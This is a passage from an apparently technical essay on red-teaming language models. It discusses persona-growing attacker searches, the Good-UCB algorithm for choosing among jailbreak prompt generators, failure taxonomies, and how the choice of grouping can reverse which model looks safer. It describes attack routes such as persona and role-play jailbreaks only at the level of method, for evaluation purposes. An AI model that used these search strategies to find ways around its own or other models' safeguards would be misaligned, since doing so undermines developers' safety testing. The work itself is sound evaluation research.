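An attacker model can add to a list as it finds new ways to make the target model fail. DACE allows this only within its grid, where the attacker can fill an empty cell but can't add a new category. Yu and colleagues also describe PIA, which grows a set of personas by deriving new ones from earlier ones. When a persona succeeds, the personas it was derived from also get credit, which steers the search towards families of personas that work. According to Yu and colleagues, this leads PIA towards high-risk personas but doesn't reward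 it for covering the range of possible ones.

A tester with several prompt generators has to decide which one to use next. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) studies this choice for power grids. Grid operators may have only minutes to find which of more than 100,000 possible faults could cause a collapse. A program that suggests faults to simulate usually concentrates on a few of the dangerous ones, and which ones it suggests depends on design choices that the paper calls "sometimes arbitrary". The paper therefore uses several programs with different designs.

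Their algorithm, Good-UCB, applies the Good–Turing estimate to the dangerous items alone. Let $n_i$ be the number of draws from generator $i$ so far, and $U_i$ the number of distinct failures that it has produced once and that haven't appeared anywhere else. After $t$ draws in total, the tester uses the generator with the highest value of

$$\frac{U_i}{n_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_i}}.$$

The first term estimates how likely the generator is to produce a failure that nobody has seen yet. The second is a bonus for generators with few draws, whose estimates are less certain.

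The generator most likely to produce new failures may not be the one with the highest failure rate. Suppose generator A produces 200 failures in 1,000 prompts, all repeats of the same five jailbreaks, while generator B produces only 12, nine of them new. A has a failure rate of 20%, but its estimated chance of producing something new is zero, compared with 0.9% for B. A worst-source report should give A's rate, while a team looking for unknown failures should spend more time on B.

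When failures are rare, though, the bonus mostly determines the choice. The value of $C$ in one of the paper's proofs is about 4.2, which gives both generators a bonus of about 0.40 in this example. With an advantage of 0.009, B would get only about 5% more prompts than A before the algorithm switched back. A tester could choose a smaller $C$, but that proof would no longer apply.

Good-UCB can need far fewer draws than equal sampling when there are many failures to find. Suppose each of 10 generators draws from its own set of 100,000 prompts, all equally likely. In one set, 10% of the prompts cause a failure, and in each of the other nine, 0.2% do. The testers want undiscovered failures to make up less than 0.1% of every set. A formula from Bubeck and colleagues for very large sets predicts about 1.1 million draws for Good-UCB and 4.6 million for equal sampling. The formula assumes that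 the sets don't overlap, but Good-UCB also performed well in simulations without that assumption.

To apply the method to language models, testers have to decide when two failures count as the same. If every distinct prompt counts as a new failure, nearly every failure appears once, $U_i/n_i$ is just the failure rate, and A looks best again. If all cybercrime counts as one failure, the algorithm stops prioritizing cybercrime after two examples. Even an adaptive search therefore needs a sensible taxonomy of failures.

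### How the grouping can reverse a comparison

The five routes differ in what they can reach and in which decisions most affect the result.

| Route | Coverage | Realism | Main cost | Decisive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Every named combination, however rare in use | Depends on who writes the prompts | Sampling every cell | Which categories to drop or merge |
| Clusters | What people have already sent | High for real traffic | Collecting and cleaning text | Number of clusters and details removed |
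| Handwritten scenarios | Anything the writers imagine | Uneven | Expert time and simulation | Which scenarios to keep |
| Unnamed or partly labelled groups | Large enough slices, or known groups | Same as the data | Repeated answers or some labels | Minimum size, features and known groups |
| Growing list | Whatever the attackers or generators can reach | Often low | Continued searching | What counts as a new failure |

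Clusters and unnamed groups suit a developer worried about ordinary users of an existing product. For dangers that rarely appear in traffic, such as help with biological weapons, a taxonomy or handwritten scenarios work better because the developer can include those dangers deliberately. A growing list is the most natural choice against attackers. A developer can combine these routes, since adding sources never lowers the true maximum. But a taxonomy with 120 cells would already need 360 million prompts, none producing a catastrophic output, to bound its worst cell at one in a million.

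The choice of groups can change which of two models looks safer, even when the prompts and answers stay the same. In this invented example, the four kinds of prompt are equally common, and the numbers are failures per 10,000 prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime, role play | 6 | 4 |
| Cybercrime, slang | 0 | 4 |
| Weapons, role play | 6 | 0 |
| Weapons, slang | 0 | 0 |
| Worst category | 3 | 4 |
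| Worst style | 6 | 2 |

Model A fails only in role play, and model B fails only on cybercrime. Grouping the results by category makes A look safer, because each category mixes A's bad role-play results with its perfect slang results. Grouping by style makes B look safer. A developer who chose the grouping after seeing the results could choose which model looks safer, so it's better to fix the groups beforehand and publish the failure rate for every combination of category and style. Readers could then regroup the results themselves.

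### Checks on a published list

A reader can test a published list of sources by removing the worst one and checking how far the maximum failure rate falls. In the three-source example, the persona source has a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ and the next worst has $10^{-6}$, so a developer who hadn't thought of personas would have reported a maximum 100 times too low. A gap that large suggests that another missing source could also be much worse than anything on the list, though a small gap doesn't prove that the list is complete.

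It's best to leave out whole families of sources. Leaving out the cell for role play about fraud is an easy test if the other role-play cells stay in. Leaving out all 12 role-play cells is a harder and more informative test. Yu and colleagues' test of multi-message attacks is a good example, since it leaves out a whole way of attacking.

The developer should also report what share of recent traffic fits none of the listed sources. To measure this, the people or models sorting a sample of prompts need a "none of these" option. LDA, as Oren and colleagues used it, assigns every sentence a topic, and the DACE grid assigns every attack a cell, so neither can show that something falls outside its categories. If 3% of prompts could not have come from any listed source, the contamination bound on the failure rate in use is at least 3%. A share near zero is less informative, because a prompt that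 seems to fit a listed source may still contain an unlisted trigger.

Finally, the developer should publish every source that it removed, merged or rewrote, with the reason and the last measured failure rate. It should report the maximum with and without the removed sources, and if a source has no reliable measurement, it should state that instead of leaving the source out. The disclosure can be short. Yu and colleagues explain both of their removals in one paragraph, from which a reader can tell that the grid shouldn't be used unchanged to test a model with a code interpreter.
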